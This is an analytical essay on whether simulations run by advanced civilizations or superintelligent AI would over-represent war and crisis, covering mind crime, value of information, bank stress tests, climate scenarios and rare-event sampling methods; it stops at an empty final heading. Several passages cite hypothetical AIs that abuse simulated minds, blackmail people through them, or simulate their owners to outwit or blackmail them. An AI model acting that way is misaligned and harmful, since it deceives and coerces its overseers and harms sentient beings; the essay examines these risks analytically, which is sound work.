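# Why strategic simulations may concentrate on conflict, crisis and worst cases

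## The argument and what it assumes

A strategic simulation is a simulation of agents or societies run to predict rivals, test plans or prepare for bargaining. Armed forces already use a crude version, the computer war game. Writers on the long-term future consider much more detailed simulations, in which an advanced civilization or a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might model its rivals so closely that the modelled people have experiences of their own. The worry is that such simulations would contain far more war, collapse and coercion than the world outside them, and that any inhabitants able to feel would therefore suffer unusually much.

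Suppose a power wants a strip of its neighbour's territory. It would rather buy the land than fight for it, and it wants to know the lowest price the neighbour would accept. It builds a model of the neighbour, including its leadership, army and public, makes the offer to the simulated leaders, and runs the simulation until their answer and its consequences are clear. It then repeats the simulation with a different price or timing, perhaps many thousands of times. In some runs the neighbour sells and life goes on much as expected. A run of this expected course, which the power keeps for comparison, is called a baseline run. In other runs the neighbour refuses, the power blockades its ports and a war follows. A run that contains a war, a collapse, an act of coercion or a comparable disaster is called a crisis run. The real neighbour may well sell in the end without any fighting, but if the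 simulated people can feel, those in the blockaded ports will still have suffered hunger.

### Where the argument comes from

Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, asks whether space colonization would increase the amount of suffering in the universe, and he thinks simulations are one way it could. He suggests that AIs at war might simulate the outcomes of many hypothetical interactions with an adversary, perhaps using a much improved form of Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to choose a move by trying out many continuations. He compares this to the strategy game *Total War: Rome II*, whose computer opponent also tries out imaginary actions, though very primitive ones. A planner that needed accurate answers about real battles would have to simulate them in detail, and Tomasik thinks that detail would make the simulations matter far more morally.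 He expects something better to replace Monte Carlo tree search, but he doubts that planning will ever do without simulations of some sort.

In this short passage, Tomasik says the simulations would include wars, modeled in fine detail. He does not say that wars would take up a larger share of the simulations than they do of history. He also expects simulations of evolution on other planets and of a civilization's own possible futures.

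The moral side of the argument is usually called mind crime, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for moral harm done inside a computation that contains sentient minds. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, describe an AI that creates conscious beings within its own mind and potentially abuses them, and they conclude that regulators may need to monitor harms that occur entirely inside the machine. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, devote a section to mind crime. Their first example, from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an AI that creates conscious simulations of human beings, places them in different situations to study psychology and sociology, and then destroys them. They add an AI that simulates the evolution of life, partly to judge whether it should expect to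 meet other civilizations, and an AI that mistreats minds to blackmail someone who cares about them.

Most of this involves no malice. One pathway that Sotala and Gloor list is indifference, in which a superintelligence that puts no value on avoiding suffering creates large numbers of sentient simulations because they further its objectives. The power with the territorial dispute could be similarly indifferent. It runs its simulations to find a price, and the hunger in the ports is a by-product.

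Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why the number of modeled people could get so large. An AI trying to predict a person has an incentive to model them in detail, and it may consider many possible versions because it is unsure what the person is like. Since it isn't limited to one model per person, an AI on a planet of seven billion could consider many times that number. The entry applies the same reasoning to whole civilizations. An AI might examine the possible origins and futures of alien societies because it suspects that some are nearby or that one of them is simulating it. It might also care about the effects its decisions have through copies of itself inside alien simulations.

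*Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad 2023), a report for the Sentience Institute, comes closest to treating strategy as a purpose in its own right. Its list of simulations that might contain catastrophic amounts of suffering includes research on military conflict "to gain strategic insight". Saad presumes that researchers who wanted to estimate frequencies would run such simulations in large numbers.

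### Five premises

None of these writers sets the argument out in full. It seems to need five premises:

1. Advanced actors simulate other agents and societies in order to forecast what they will do and to bargain with them.
2. Crises make up a larger share of their runs than of the real course of events.
3. Some of the inhabitants are sentient.
4. Inhabitants of crisis runs suffer more, per unit of time that they experience, than inhabitants of baseline runs.
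5. Simulations that actors run for other purposes are not as bad.

The sources above assert parts of this argument, but no work found so far measures all of it. None of these sources estimates what share of the simulation runs would be crises.

It is fairly plausible that advanced actors would run simulations at all. Saad points out that even a superintelligence has limited computing power. It could not calculate a society's future exactly from fundamental physics, so it would need approximations, and simulations are often good ones. He also takes seriously the possibility that superintelligent AI arrives first and has better research methods, in which case the large social simulations might never be run, but he advises against being very confident of this.

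The argument's distinctive claim is that simulations over-represent crises, and this is the claim that the sources above support least. In another of Saad's examples, researchers might estimate the likelihood of nuclear war by simulating many variations of the 21st century and observing how often one occurs. If their model is accurate, nuclear wars will occur in the simulations about as often as they would in the real world. An actor can run an enormous number of simulations this way without over-representing disasters. Over-representation needs some further reason, such as a planner deliberately starting runs in bad situations or exploring what follows from hostile moves that the rival would rarely make.

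Some motives for studying rivals would also skew the simulations towards something other than crises. *Our Reality: A Simulation Run by a Paperclip Maximizer*, an essay on the possibility that humans live in a simulation, describes a hypothetical AI that is expanding through space and wants to know what other superintelligences it may meet. To find out, it simulates a vast number of histories that lead from biological life to artificial superintelligence. Those simulations would over-represent the period just before a superintelligence appears, which may or may not be violent.

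LessWrong's entry on mind crime says that simulated people would suffer through whatever hypothetical scenarios an AI tested. War is surely worse to live through than peace, but how much worse is less clear, because people sometimes report better lives than their conditions suggest. Sotala and Gloor cite a study of slum-dwellers in Calcutta whose life satisfaction was lower than that of more affluent people but higher than one might expect. They add that the study mainly concerned satisfaction, which can vary independently of negative feelings, so it is limited evidence about suffering.

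The premise about other purposes matters only if "unusually much" means more than in other simulations, not more than in the real world. Some simulations run for other purposes could be comparably grim. Saad's list also includes war games for entertainment, in which dozens of simulated beings die in a typical round of play, and virtual economies whose workers might be most productive in a state of anxious concentration. He also considers people who create victims because they want to hurt someone.

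### Sentience as a condition

Unlike the other premises, the premise that some inhabitants are sentient is a condition of the argument. The choice of scenarios has direct moral importance for the inhabitants only if some of them can feel. If none can, even a thousand simulated famines contain no suffering. One can therefore examine which scenarios a planner would choose without first settling what consciousness is, as long as the conclusion states this condition.

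Greene (2020) argues briefly in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that the condition would hold. He says that most philosophers of mind accept that mental states are substrate-independent, meaning that something other than a brain could have them. If they are right, we should think that the agents in advanced simulations are conscious. Bostrom and Shulman also tentatively accept substrate-independence, and hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. But substrate-independence means only that a computer could have experiences if it carried out the right processes. Whether a strategist's model of a foreign public carries them out depends on how the strategist builds it.

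The AI in *Our Reality* wants to save its resources for other goals, so it leaves detail out of its simulations, and many of the apparent people in them may not be conscious. Arbital notes that an efficient predictor might work with a probability distribution over the traits a person could have and never compute any specific person. The entry adds that such a model could still contain enough person-like computation to be conscious. Consciousness doesn't guarantee suffering, however. Arbital gives the example of an AI's internal subsystems, which might be conscious but lack any machinery for pleasure and pain. Suffering is a greater concern in a model of a rival population, since fear and pain affect what people do in a war and an accurate model would presumably have to represent them somehow.

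An actor with scruples might also deliberately avoid creating sentient models. A commenter on the Arbital entry proposes that a sufficiently sophisticated AI could have preferences about its own reasoning and so avoid thoughts that its makers would condemn. A reply in the same discussion is that the AI may be unable to learn which computations count as people without simulating people. Neither side has a worked-out system to support its view, and the proposal helps only with actors that care about avoiding sentient models.

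In 2023, Saad estimated how likely the condition is to hold for large-scale social simulations, which he defines as simulations of at least tens of thousands of interacting minds with some cognitive processing inside each. If no near-term catastrophe or strict regulation halts progress, he thinks it more than 90% likely that people will run at least thousands of these within a century, for research, entertainment or economic purposes. He thinks it only about 60% likely that large-scale simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, given that nothing halts technological progress in the next century.

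If conscious simulations do become feasible, Saad thinks there is about a 40% chance that we will run them at scale (at least thousands of them) without believing that the minds inside are conscious. He gives about a 60% chance that we will run them at scale intentionally, and about a 25% chance that they won't be run at scale. These add up to 125% because, as Saad explains, people could run some conscious simulations knowingly and others unknowingly, or different actors could disagree about the same simulations. The 25% includes about 5% for a universal ban and about 15% for a future in which humans lose control to artificial agents that choose not to run them.

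Together, the figures imply a chance of about 45% (75% of 60%) that thousands of large simulations with conscious minds will come to exist. That is one philosopher's judgement, and it covers simulations run for any purpose, so the chance for strategic simulations of that size should be lower. But his threshold excludes small simulations, such as a state's model of only forty ministers and generals in a neighbouring country, even if those simulated people experienced the war vividly. Saad also expects large simulations without conscious minds to outnumber those with them, even in futures where simulated conscious minds outnumber humans.

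### Share, density and total

Three quantities are easy to confuse in this debate. The crisis share is the fraction of runs that contain a crisis. Total suffering is all the suffering in a set of runs, added up across inhabitants and time. Suffering density is that total divided by the total time the inhabitants experience.

A high share of crisis runs need not mean a high density. Suppose the power in the territorial dispute makes 100 runs, each with the same number of inhabitants, all sentient, and 80 of the runs contain a war. It stops each war run after one simulated month, because by then it knows who will win, but it lets the 20 peaceful runs continue for ten years to see whether the deal holds. The war runs then account for only about 3% of the time the inhabitants experience, and the density may be close to that of ordinary peace. If the war runs lasted as long as the peaceful ones,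 the same share would give a very different density.

Total suffering can also change while its density stays the same. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one, other things being equal. On this view, if the power repeats its whole set of runs, total suffering doubles but density doesn't change. They also propose that a computation produces the same experience when it runs at twice the speed, so density should be measured per hour of experienced time rather than clock time.

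Sotala and Gloor make a related distinction between astronomical suffering outcomes and net suffering outcomes. In an astronomical suffering outcome, only a fraction of the population may suffer severely, but the population is so large that their suffering outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, people whose lives consist mostly of suffering outnumber those whose lives are mostly happy. A civilization could reach the astronomical outcome with peaceful simulations and a low density of suffering by running enough of them.

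Tomasik's case against space colonization is mainly about the total amount of suffering. Unless the suffering density of future computations were exceedingly low, he writes, more computation would probably mean more suffering, and that holds even if nobody ever simulates a war. The argument about crises is that suffering is denser in strategic simulations, so that an hour of experience inside one is worse on average than an hour elsewhere. A vast programme of simulations could still add far more suffering than a few small ones, even if only the small ones were worse than average.

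## How planners choose which societies, periods and scenarios to simulate

A planner can fill its simulations with crises before any of them starts, simply by choosing where they begin. Computing costs something even for a superintelligence, so it has to decide which runs are worth paying for. The usual test in decision theory is the value of information, which is how much better the planner expects to do if it sees the result before it acts. Write U(a, s) for how well the planner does when it takes action a and the world turns out to be in state s, and E for the average over possible states. Then

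value of information = E[max U(a, s)] − max E[U(a, s)]

where each maximum is over the planner's possible actions. On the left, the planner learns the state and then picks the best action for it. On the right, it has to pick one action for all the states. If the same action is best in every state, the difference is zero and the run isn't worth doing.

Suppose the power that wants a strip of its neighbour's land values it at 150. It can offer 100, which the neighbour will certainly accept, and gain 50. Or it can offer 60, and either gain 90 if the neighbour accepts or lose 200 in a war if the neighbour refuses. With a 90% chance of acceptance, the low offer is worth 61 on average, so without more information the power makes it. If a perfect simulation could reveal the neighbour's answer, the power would offer 60 when that would work and 100 when it wouldn't, for an average of 86, so the simulation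 is worth 25. At a 99.9% chance of acceptance it is worth only about 0.25, and at a 1% chance about 0.4, because in both cases the power is already fairly sure which offer to make.

A worse war makes the simulation more valuable, but only up to a point. If war would cost 2,000, checking the 0.1% risk of refusal is worth about 2 instead of 0.25. In the 90% case, the value stops rising at 36, because once war costs more than 310 the power would offer 100 anyway to avoid the risk, and could use the simulation only to learn whether it is overpaying.

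So a planner should generally prefer uncertain turning points with a lot at stake to quiet periods when its choices matter little. This raises the share of crises among simulations, but only to a limited extent, because the planner uses the value of information to choose questions, and the answers may be peaceful. If the simulation is accurate, nine out of ten low offers still end in a sale and one in ten ends in war, though that is far more war than most pairs of neighbours experience in a typical year. Some quiet questions are valuable too, such as whether the neighbour's economy will outgrow the power's own in the next decade. As runs take less compute, a planner can also include more low-value runs.

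### Stress tests

Crises tend to take up a larger share of simulations when planners choose the disaster itself instead of a situation that might lead to one. Bank supervisors do this every year in stress tests, which use deliberately severe conditions to see whether a plan or institution fails. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* describes two courses that the economy could take from early 2026 to early 2029, each defined by 28 variables, such as unemployment, share prices and growth abroad. The baseline is close to the average projection of professional forecasters. The severely adverse scenario is a global recession that begins when investors suddenly become reluctant to take risks.

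| | Baseline | Severely adverse |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment | 4.6% for most of 2026, then falls to 4.2% | Rises from 4.5% to 10% by the third quarter of 2027 |
| US real GDP | Growth rises to about 2.1% a year | Falls 4.6% from peak to trough |
| Share prices | Rise 4–5% a year | Fall about 58% in three quarters |
| House prices | Rise gradually | Fall 30% |
| Commercial property prices | Rise 4–5% a year | Fall 39% |
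| Stock market volatility index | Between 22 and 26 | Peaks at 72 |

The figure for the fall in GDP comes from a comparison that the Federal Reserve (2026) published with the results in June. In the previous year's severe scenario, GDP fell by 7.8%, although unemployment also reached 10%.

The Federal Reserve applies these conditions to each large bank's accounts as they stood at the end of 2025. It estimates the bank's losses, revenues and expenses to work out how much capital the bank would have left. It also tests banks with large trading operations against a sudden market shock, and some banks against the default of their largest counterparty. It then uses the results to help set capital requirements. *Fed annual stress test finds banks resilient in severe recession scenario* (Wolak, 2026) reports that the 2026 test modelled $708 billion in losses and that all 32 banks stayed above their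 minimum capital levels.

The Federal Reserve makes a policy decision about how severe the recession in its stress test should be. Its guides give a range of values for several variables, and in 2026 it mostly picked values in or near the most severe third. It also generally makes the scenario harsher when the economy is expanding or asset prices have risen, so that the test doesn't reinforce the boom. A strategist who followed the same rule would simulate the worst disasters when things were going well.

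One of these two scenarios is a severe recession. American unemployment has reached 10% in only three spells since the Second World War, so the test greatly over-represents severe recessions, and the Federal Reserve says that neither scenario is a forecast. But the test doesn't simulate people living through the recession. It represents unemployment as a series of quarterly numbers, and the supervisor can estimate loan losses from these without modelling what it is like to lose a job.

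Scenario designers also face some pressure not to make their scenarios too severe. According to FindKnowDo's *Associations Ask Fed to Recalibrate "Overly Severe" 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, six trade associations argued that the scenario should stick to risks that banks might plausibly face, since it directly affects how much capital they must hold. Banks have an interest in an easier test, and the Federal Reserve largely kept the proposed severity. But a strategic planner would have a similar reason for restraint, because preparing for a war much worse than any it could face would waste resources on defence.

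### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

The Federal Reserve already has a good idea of what hurts a bank, but a planner that doesn't know what would make its plan fail has to search for it. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the American research institute RAND, is a way to do that search when people can't agree on the probabilities.

The analysts start with a proposed plan. They list the uncertain factors that might affect it, give each a range, and run a computer model of the plan in hundreds or thousands of futures that combine different values. They then use a statistical algorithm to find a short description of the conditions that fits most of the runs in which the plan misses its goals. For a city's water plan, this might be a dry climate and fast population growth. Then they revise the plan and test it again. Decision-makers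 consider probabilities late in the process, when they ask whether the dangerous conditions are likely enough to justify paying for a sturdier plan.

Analysts often spread the futures fairly evenly over the ranges, which can greatly over-represent unlikely conditions. Suppose the low offer for the neighbour's land fails only if the neighbour's harvest and its ally's resolve are both in the upper half of their possible ranges, and that each independently has a 10% chance of being there. The offer would fail 1% of the time in reality, but it fails in 25% of evenly spread runs. The power doesn't need to weight those runs back down, as it would in importance sampling, because it isn't estimating how often the plan fails. If it then runs more simulations of the conditions where the plan fails, the share of failures rises further.

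But a failed plan isn't always a crisis for the people in the simulation. The neighbour might refuse because it has found a richer buyer, and its people would then do well. A plan can also succeed for the power while people suffer, as when a blockade quickly starves the ports into submission. The search concentrates on whatever threatens the planner's goals, and how much those threats overlap with suffering depends on the goals.

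### RCP8.5, an over-used worst case

In climate research, for example, thousands of researchers can choose among emissions scenarios. In one of these, RCP8.5, the world keeps increasing its use of fossil fuels and has no climate policy. The 8.5 is the extra heating of the planet by 2100, in watts per square metre. Its successor is SSP5-8.5.

Researchers used these scenarios heavily. *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (Pielke, 2026) says that tens of thousands of papers relied on them or on another high-emissions scenario, SSP3-7.0. Pielke is a critic of the scenarios, and his figure is a round number for all three together. Because it is a count rather than a share, it doesn't show how far their use exceeded what they deserved.

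Antena 3's *Oamenii de știință spun acum că scenariul apocaliptic RCP 8.5 nu este* recounts that Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi had already argued in 2017 that the assumed growth in coal use was unrealistic and that RCP8.5 was extremely unlikely. Pielke also notes that researchers often called the scenario "business as usual", and he quotes two prominent scientists who still defended that label in 2021. Readers who accept that label will mistake a study of a worst case (a crisis run, in this report's terms) for a study of the expected future (a baseline run).

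Planners can still have good reasons to use a severe scenario. Weather varies so much from year to year that the effect of a small amount of warming can be hard to detect, and strong warming makes the effect easier to see. A severe scenario also covers tail risk, the small chance of a very bad outcome. An engineer designing a sea wall needs to know about more than the most likely sea level. Even emissions below those in RCP8.5 could cause severe warming if the climate is more sensitive than expected.

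SSP5-8.5 remained part of the official set through 2025. In April 2026 the committee that designs scenarios for the main international comparison of climate models published a new set of seven and left it out. In its paper, which Pielke quotes, the committee calls the old high emissions "implausible" and gives cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emissions as the reasons. Pielke agrees that they are implausible but rejects this explanation. If the committee is right, RCP8.5 may once have been a fair worst case that the world has since avoided. The committee still wants the set to include a high level of climate change in case policy fails, according to a longer passage from the paper that Robson quotes in *RIP RCP8.5*, an otherwise hostile post. In the same passage, the committee adds that many of the old low-emissions paths no longer fit observed trends.

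I doubt an advanced planner would repeat all of this. Mistaking a worst case for a baseline is an error that a competent forecaster would have a strong incentive to correct. But even a competent forecaster would have reason to choose scenarios that produce clear signals. A power that wants to know how its neighbour's government responds to pressure will learn faster from simulating a harsh blockade than a mild one.

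Simulating a larger shock would also take fewer runs. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a response that is twice as large takes about a quarter as many runs to detect. If both the response and the suffering grow in proportion to the shock, doubling the shock doubles the suffering in each run but halves the total across all runs.

### Simulating whole civilizations

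A few writers have tried to work out what an advanced civilization would simulate if it could simulate entire worlds. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) list possible goals and guess how many simulations each would take. An early hostile AI might simulate its owners tens to thousands of times to outwit or blackmail them. A civilization that wanted to resurrect its dead might need to simulate the past only once. Simulations for entertainment could be very common.

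Two of Turchin and colleagues' categories are close to strategic simulation. In a Fermi simulation, an alien civilization models other civilizations to find out why it doesn't see any and what kinds of catastrophe destroy them. In a singularity simulation, an AI models the origin of AI under different starting conditions. It might do this to find out what other AIs exist, so that it can trade with those it can't contact, by predicting what they would agree to. Turchin and colleagues think a Fermi simulation of humanity would probably run from about 1900 to the arrival of superintelligent AI, roughly 150 years in which people make most of the critical choices. A singularity simulation would model the time around the first such AI, when they expect the risks of a global catastrophe to peak.

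This fits the value of information fairly well. But their largest number, perhaps trillions, is for singularity simulations meant to make every possible hostile AI unsure whether it is in a simulation, and so afraid to harm humans. The simulator doesn't need to learn anything from most of these runs.

They also expect the catastrophe to be "highly probable" in a Fermi simulation, since the simulator picks starting conditions that test whether one will occur. Their example is a simulated nuclear arms race between two powers, run to see how often it ends in a war from which the civilization can't recover. I think this overstates the case. The simulator chooses the arms race but has to leave the outcome open, or it couldn't learn how often war occurs. A single run is most informative when war and peace are about equally likely. A simulator that looked for such cases would see war in about half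 its runs, but one studying arms races in general would see war only as often as they really lead to it.

Turchin and colleagues expect most simulations to end once they have served their purpose. A singularity simulation would stop soon after the simulated civilization builds a superintelligent AI, because that AI would start running simulations of its own, which would sharply increase the computing power needed. They expect other simulations to stop after a catastrophe. If our own world is one of these simulations, they think it will probably end within tens to hundreds of years.

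The general rule seems right, since a planner has no reason to compute results it won't use. But when the run can stop depends on the question. If the planner only wants to know whether war breaks out, it can stop the run when the first missiles launch. If it wants to know whether the civilization recovers, as in the arms race example, the run has to continue through the famine and the years of rebuilding. The stopping point also affects suffering density.

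This work is hard to use as evidence of what planners would choose, because it reasons from our own position. Turchin and colleagues ask what kind of simulation humanity is most likely to be in, and they conclude that a Fermi or singularity simulation best explains our position in the early 21st century. Someone who doubts that we live in a simulation gets no evidence from this about how advanced civilizations use their computing power. That leaves the argument about motives, which has to be judged without support from this work.

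They do argue that a benevolent AI would probably avoid simulating a past full of suffering. If so, the remaining simulators would be mostly indifferent or malicious, and so the least likely to leave out a scenario because it is cruel. Some planners' scruples would then reduce the number of simulations, but the planners who still ran them would be worse on average.

### Are saner species simulated less often?

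*Our Reality*, the essay about an AI that simulates civilizations to find out which rivals it will meet in space, claims that "saner species aren't simulated as frequently". A saner species here is one wise enough to build only aligned AI, which shares its makers' values. The essay argues that there are far fewer kinds of aligned AI than unaligned AI, so the simulator needs fewer runs to get a good sample of the aligned kinds.

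The statistical reasoning is sound if the premise is true. When a researcher samples from several groups to estimate an overall average, the most efficient plan gives each group a number of runs in proportion to its size multiplied by how much its members vary. Suppose that 20% of civilizations are sane and the rest are reckless, and that the reckless ones produce AIs that vary four times as much. The sane civilizations should then get only about 6% of the runs. If both groups vary equally, the sane ones should get 20%, the same as their share of civilizations.

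The premise is much less certain. An aligned AI has the values of the species that made it, and those could differ greatly between planets. A commenter on the essay objects that aligned AIs may also expand aggressively, so a simulator that wants accurate expectations has to include them. The simulator would also need to tell which species are sane before simulating them. The essay lists the possibility that an AI could estimate the distribution of rivals without simulating anyone.

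Even if the claim is correct, a species could be reckless about AI and still be peaceful and prosperous until it loses control of its machines.

The simulator's choice of whom to model in detail may matter as much as its choice of species. Turchin and colleagues suggest that the only conscious people in a Fermi simulation might be those who could affect the outcome, such as the roughly one thousand people they estimate are working on catastrophic risks. Another commenter on *Our Reality* thinks that most of the suffering could be fake, because nearly all the people who directly shape AI lead good lives. In such a simulation, most of the conscious people would be comfortable even if their world were close to disaster. But a strategist who wants to know whether a hungry public will turn against its government would need to model the public in detail too.

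### Baselines and the number of worst cases

Every planner needs baseline runs. To know what a blockade does to a neighbour, a planner has to compare the blockaded neighbour with the same neighbour left alone. Many kinds of crisis can share one baseline, so the peaceful runs can make up less than half of the total. By a standard result in the design of experiments, if all the runs are equally noisy, a researcher comparing k treatments with one control should give the control √k times as many runs as each treatment. A planner studying a single kind of crisis would therefore make half of its runs baseline runs. With nine kinds of crisis the baseline share falls to 25%, and with a hundred it is about 9%.

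Those figures depend on the planner needing many runs of each crisis, and it may not. The Federal Reserve tests 32 banks against one severe recession, with an added market shock for some, rather than searching through thousands of possible recessions. If a planner only wants to know whether its defences would hold, a few well-chosen wars may be enough. Even if crises then made up a high share of its simulations, they would involve very few simulated people. But choosing those wars well takes experience of what has gone wrong before. A planner facing an alien rival or a new kind of AI would have little of that experience, so it would have much more reason to search through many scenarios.

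## How sampling methods raise the share of rare disasters

After a planner chooses which societies and periods to simulate, it has to decide how to sample individual runs. This choice can multiply the share of runs that contain a crisis by hundreds or thousands, even if the planner has no special interest in disasters, because efficient methods for estimating how often a rare event happens mostly work by making it happen more often in the simulations.

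### Counting nuclear wars

The nuclear-war example in Saad's report for the Sentience Institute uses the simplest method, plain Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the researchers simulate the 21st century to its end, choosing the outcome of each uncertain event at random according to the probabilities in their model. If war occurs in k of N runs, they estimate its probability as k/N.

Simple random sampling reproduces the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't over-represent disasters. The model might overestimate the likelihood of war, but a different sampling method wouldn't fix that.

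The trouble with plain Monte Carlo is the cost. Call the true probability p. Each run either contains a war or doesn't, so the estimate from N runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). The planner usually cares about the size of this error relative to p. Being off by one in a thousand hardly matters if the probability is a half, but it makes the estimate useless if the probability is itself one in a thousand. Dividing by p gives

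relative error = √((1 − p)/(pN))

which grows without limit as p approaches zero. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) adds that with too few runs the estimate will most likely be exactly zero, because the planner never sees the event at all.

If the probability of nuclear war in a run is p = 0.001, estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes 0.999/(0.001 × 0.01) = 99,900 runs. About 100 of these contain a nuclear war.

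The number of simulated wars needed for a given precision hardly depends on how rare war is. If p were one in a million, the planner would need about 100 million runs for the same 10% error, and about 100 of them would again contain a war. The additional runs would be peaceful centuries. Reducing the error to 1%, however, would take 100 times as many runs, and about 10,000 of them would contain a war.

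The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration. If the chance of nuclear war in a century were 20%, 400 century-long runs would produce about 80 wars. That would be enough, and the planner would have little reason to use a more complicated method. Rarity is a problem mostly when runs are short or the question is narrow, such as whether this week's offer will start a war within a month.

Saad also suggests simulating how risks interact, for example how often a global climate catastrophe would lead to a global war. Plain Monte Carlo is even more wasteful here, because a simulated century without a climate catastrophe doesn't help estimate that frequency. If one century in a hundred had such a catastrophe, and one catastrophe in ten led to war, researchers would need about 90,000 runs to get 900 catastrophes and a 10% error. If they started every run with the catastrophe already under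 way, much as in a stress test, they would need only 900 runs. This would raise the share of runs with a catastrophe from 1% to 100%, though the number of catastrophes would stay the same.

### Drawing crises more often

Importance sampling is a more general way to avoid simulating centuries of peace. The planner draws histories from an altered distribution in which crises are common, then gives each history x the weight P(x)/q(x), where P(x) is its probability in the original model and q(x) is its probability in the altered one. The weighted average has the same expected value as a plain average over histories from the original model, as long as the altered distribution gives every possible crisis some chance of occurring.

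Suppose the planner alters the draws so that half the runs contain a nuclear war, and makes every kind of war more common by the same factor. Each war is then 500 times too common, so it gets a weight of 1/500, or 0.002. If 50 runs out of 100 contain a war, the estimate is 50 × 0.002/100 = 0.001, which matches the true probability. When a share s of N runs contain a war, the relative error is √((1 − s)/(sN)), which is 1/√N when s is one half. So 100 runs now give the 10% error that took 99,900 runs before. The share of runs with a war has risen from 0.1% to 50%, but the number of wars has fallen from about 100 to 50.

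The planner could go further and make 90% of the draws wars, and would then need only about 11 runs, 10 of them with wars. If every draw were a war, a single run would give the exact answer. *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression* (2019) derives this ideal distribution, which is the original one restricted to histories in which the rare event happens. The paper also explains that nobody can use this distribution because it depends on the quantity the planner is trying to find. The weight on that single run would be p itself. The half-and-half example has the same problem, because the planner must already know p to know that the weight is 0.002.

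Real methods therefore approximate the ideal. The planner guesses which events tend to lead to war and makes those more likely. It can still calculate the weight of each run, because it knows how much it changed the odds of each event along the way. But its guess will make some wars much more over-represented than others, so the weights will vary from war to war. If their standard deviation is c times their average, the number of wars needed for a 10% error is

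100 × (1 + c² − s)

With equal weights c is zero, and the formula gives the 50 wars of the ideal case. If the standard deviation equals the average, the planner needs 150 wars, more than plain Monte Carlo would need.

Sometimes the planner knows only how likely histories are relative to one another. It can then estimate the chance of war by dividing the total weight of the wars by the total weight of all the runs. Peaceful runs become useful again because they add to the denominator. The best split is then half wars and half peace, and getting the error down to 10% takes about 400 runs, 200 of them wars.

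A planner might want to estimate expected losses instead of the probability of war. The ideal method then samples each history in proportion to its probability multiplied by the size of its consequences. Suppose a border clash has a 1% chance of happening and would kill 1,000 people, while total war has a 0.01% chance and would kill a million. The clash contributes 10 expected deaths and total war contributes 100. About 91% of the ideal samples would therefore be total wars, 9% would be clashes and none would be peaceful, even though a clash is 100 times more likely than total war.

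Sampling from an altered distribution that misses something important can be worse than sampling from the original. Owen warns in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* (2018) that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give an estimate infinite variance. It may fail badly when a rare event has more than one likely form, according to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014). A planner that concentrated on wars caused by blockades would rarely draw one caused by a false radar alarm, and when it did, that run could be weighted so heavily that it distorted the whole estimate. To guard against this, a careful planner would spread its draws over many routes to war and include a fair number of ordinary histories, which keeps the share of crises below the ideal.

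### Copying runs that get close to war

Another family of methods, called multilevel splitting, does not change the model's probabilities. The planner divides a rare event into steps that are each fairly likely. When some runs reach the first step, the planner makes several copies of each and lets the copies continue with different chance events. *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020), which uses the method to study rare changes in turbulent flows, traces the idea to John von Neumann's work on the Manhattan Project and compares it to natural selection.

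A war with a probability of 0.001 might come about in three steps, each with a 10% chance once the previous one has happened: the neighbour mobilises, a blockade begins, and the blockade turns into a war. The planner starts 2,700 runs, and about 270 reach mobilisation. It makes ten copies of each and continues these 2,700 runs, of which about 270 reach a blockade. It copies those in the same way and gets about 270 wars. The estimated probability of war is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If every run that reaches a step has the same chance of reaching the next one, the relative error is about 10%.

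The table compares the methods when the probability of war is 0.001 and the planner wants a 10% error.

| Method | Runs | Runs with a war | Crisis share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 99,900 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Importance sampling, equal weights | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Importance sampling, uneven weights (c = 1) | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| Importance sampling, only relative probabilities known | 400 | 200 | 50% |
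| Splitting in three steps | 8,100 partial runs | 270 | 3.3% |

Splitting has the lowest crisis share of the alternatives to plain Monte Carlo, but it produces the most wars. Because each copy starts from a saved state, the planner simulates the years before mobilisation 2,700 times instead of 99,900. A copied person would remember a peaceful childhood that the computer simulated only once, and ten copies would each live through whatever came next. If copies count separately, as Bostrom and Shulman propose, splitting removes peaceful experience and adds experience of crises.

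### What a planner does with the savings

The planner corrects the estimate by weighting each run after it is over, multiplying the result of a war by 0.002. If the simulated people in a bombed city could feel, that small weight did not make their suffering any milder. So when we calculate suffering density, we have to count every run in full.

Importance sampling can raise or lower the total number of crises, depending on how the planner uses the computing power it saves. If the planner stops once it reaches a 10% error, ideal importance sampling halves the number of wars and removes nearly all the peaceful centuries, along with any ordinary suffering in them. Crises then make up a much larger share of the simulated centuries, but total suffering falls. If the planner instead uses its full budget of 100,000 runs, the number of wars rises from about 100 to 50,000.

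On a single question, those extra runs would cut the relative error from 10% to about 0.3%, but few decisions would need such precision. In the dispute over the strip of land, with the same gains and losses as before, the low offer is better unless the chance of refusal is above about 14%. A hundred plain runs without a war would be strong evidence that the risk is below that, so the power would not need a precise estimate. A risk of 0.1% would be close to the threshold only if the power stood to lose about 40,000 from a war, which is more than 250 times the value of the land.

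Precise estimates of a rare disaster are mainly worthwhile when the disaster would be enormous. A war that could destroy the planner's own civilization might be one example.

The planner is more likely to use the saved runs to ask more questions. With 100 runs per question instead of about 100,000, it could test a thousand combinations of price, timing and threat in the same total number of runs. Each combination would need about 50 wars, so the total would again be about 50,000. No estimate would have to be extremely precise, but the planner would need a thousand questions whose answers each depend on a rare war, and each further answer would presumably be less valuable.

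### Testing automated vehicles

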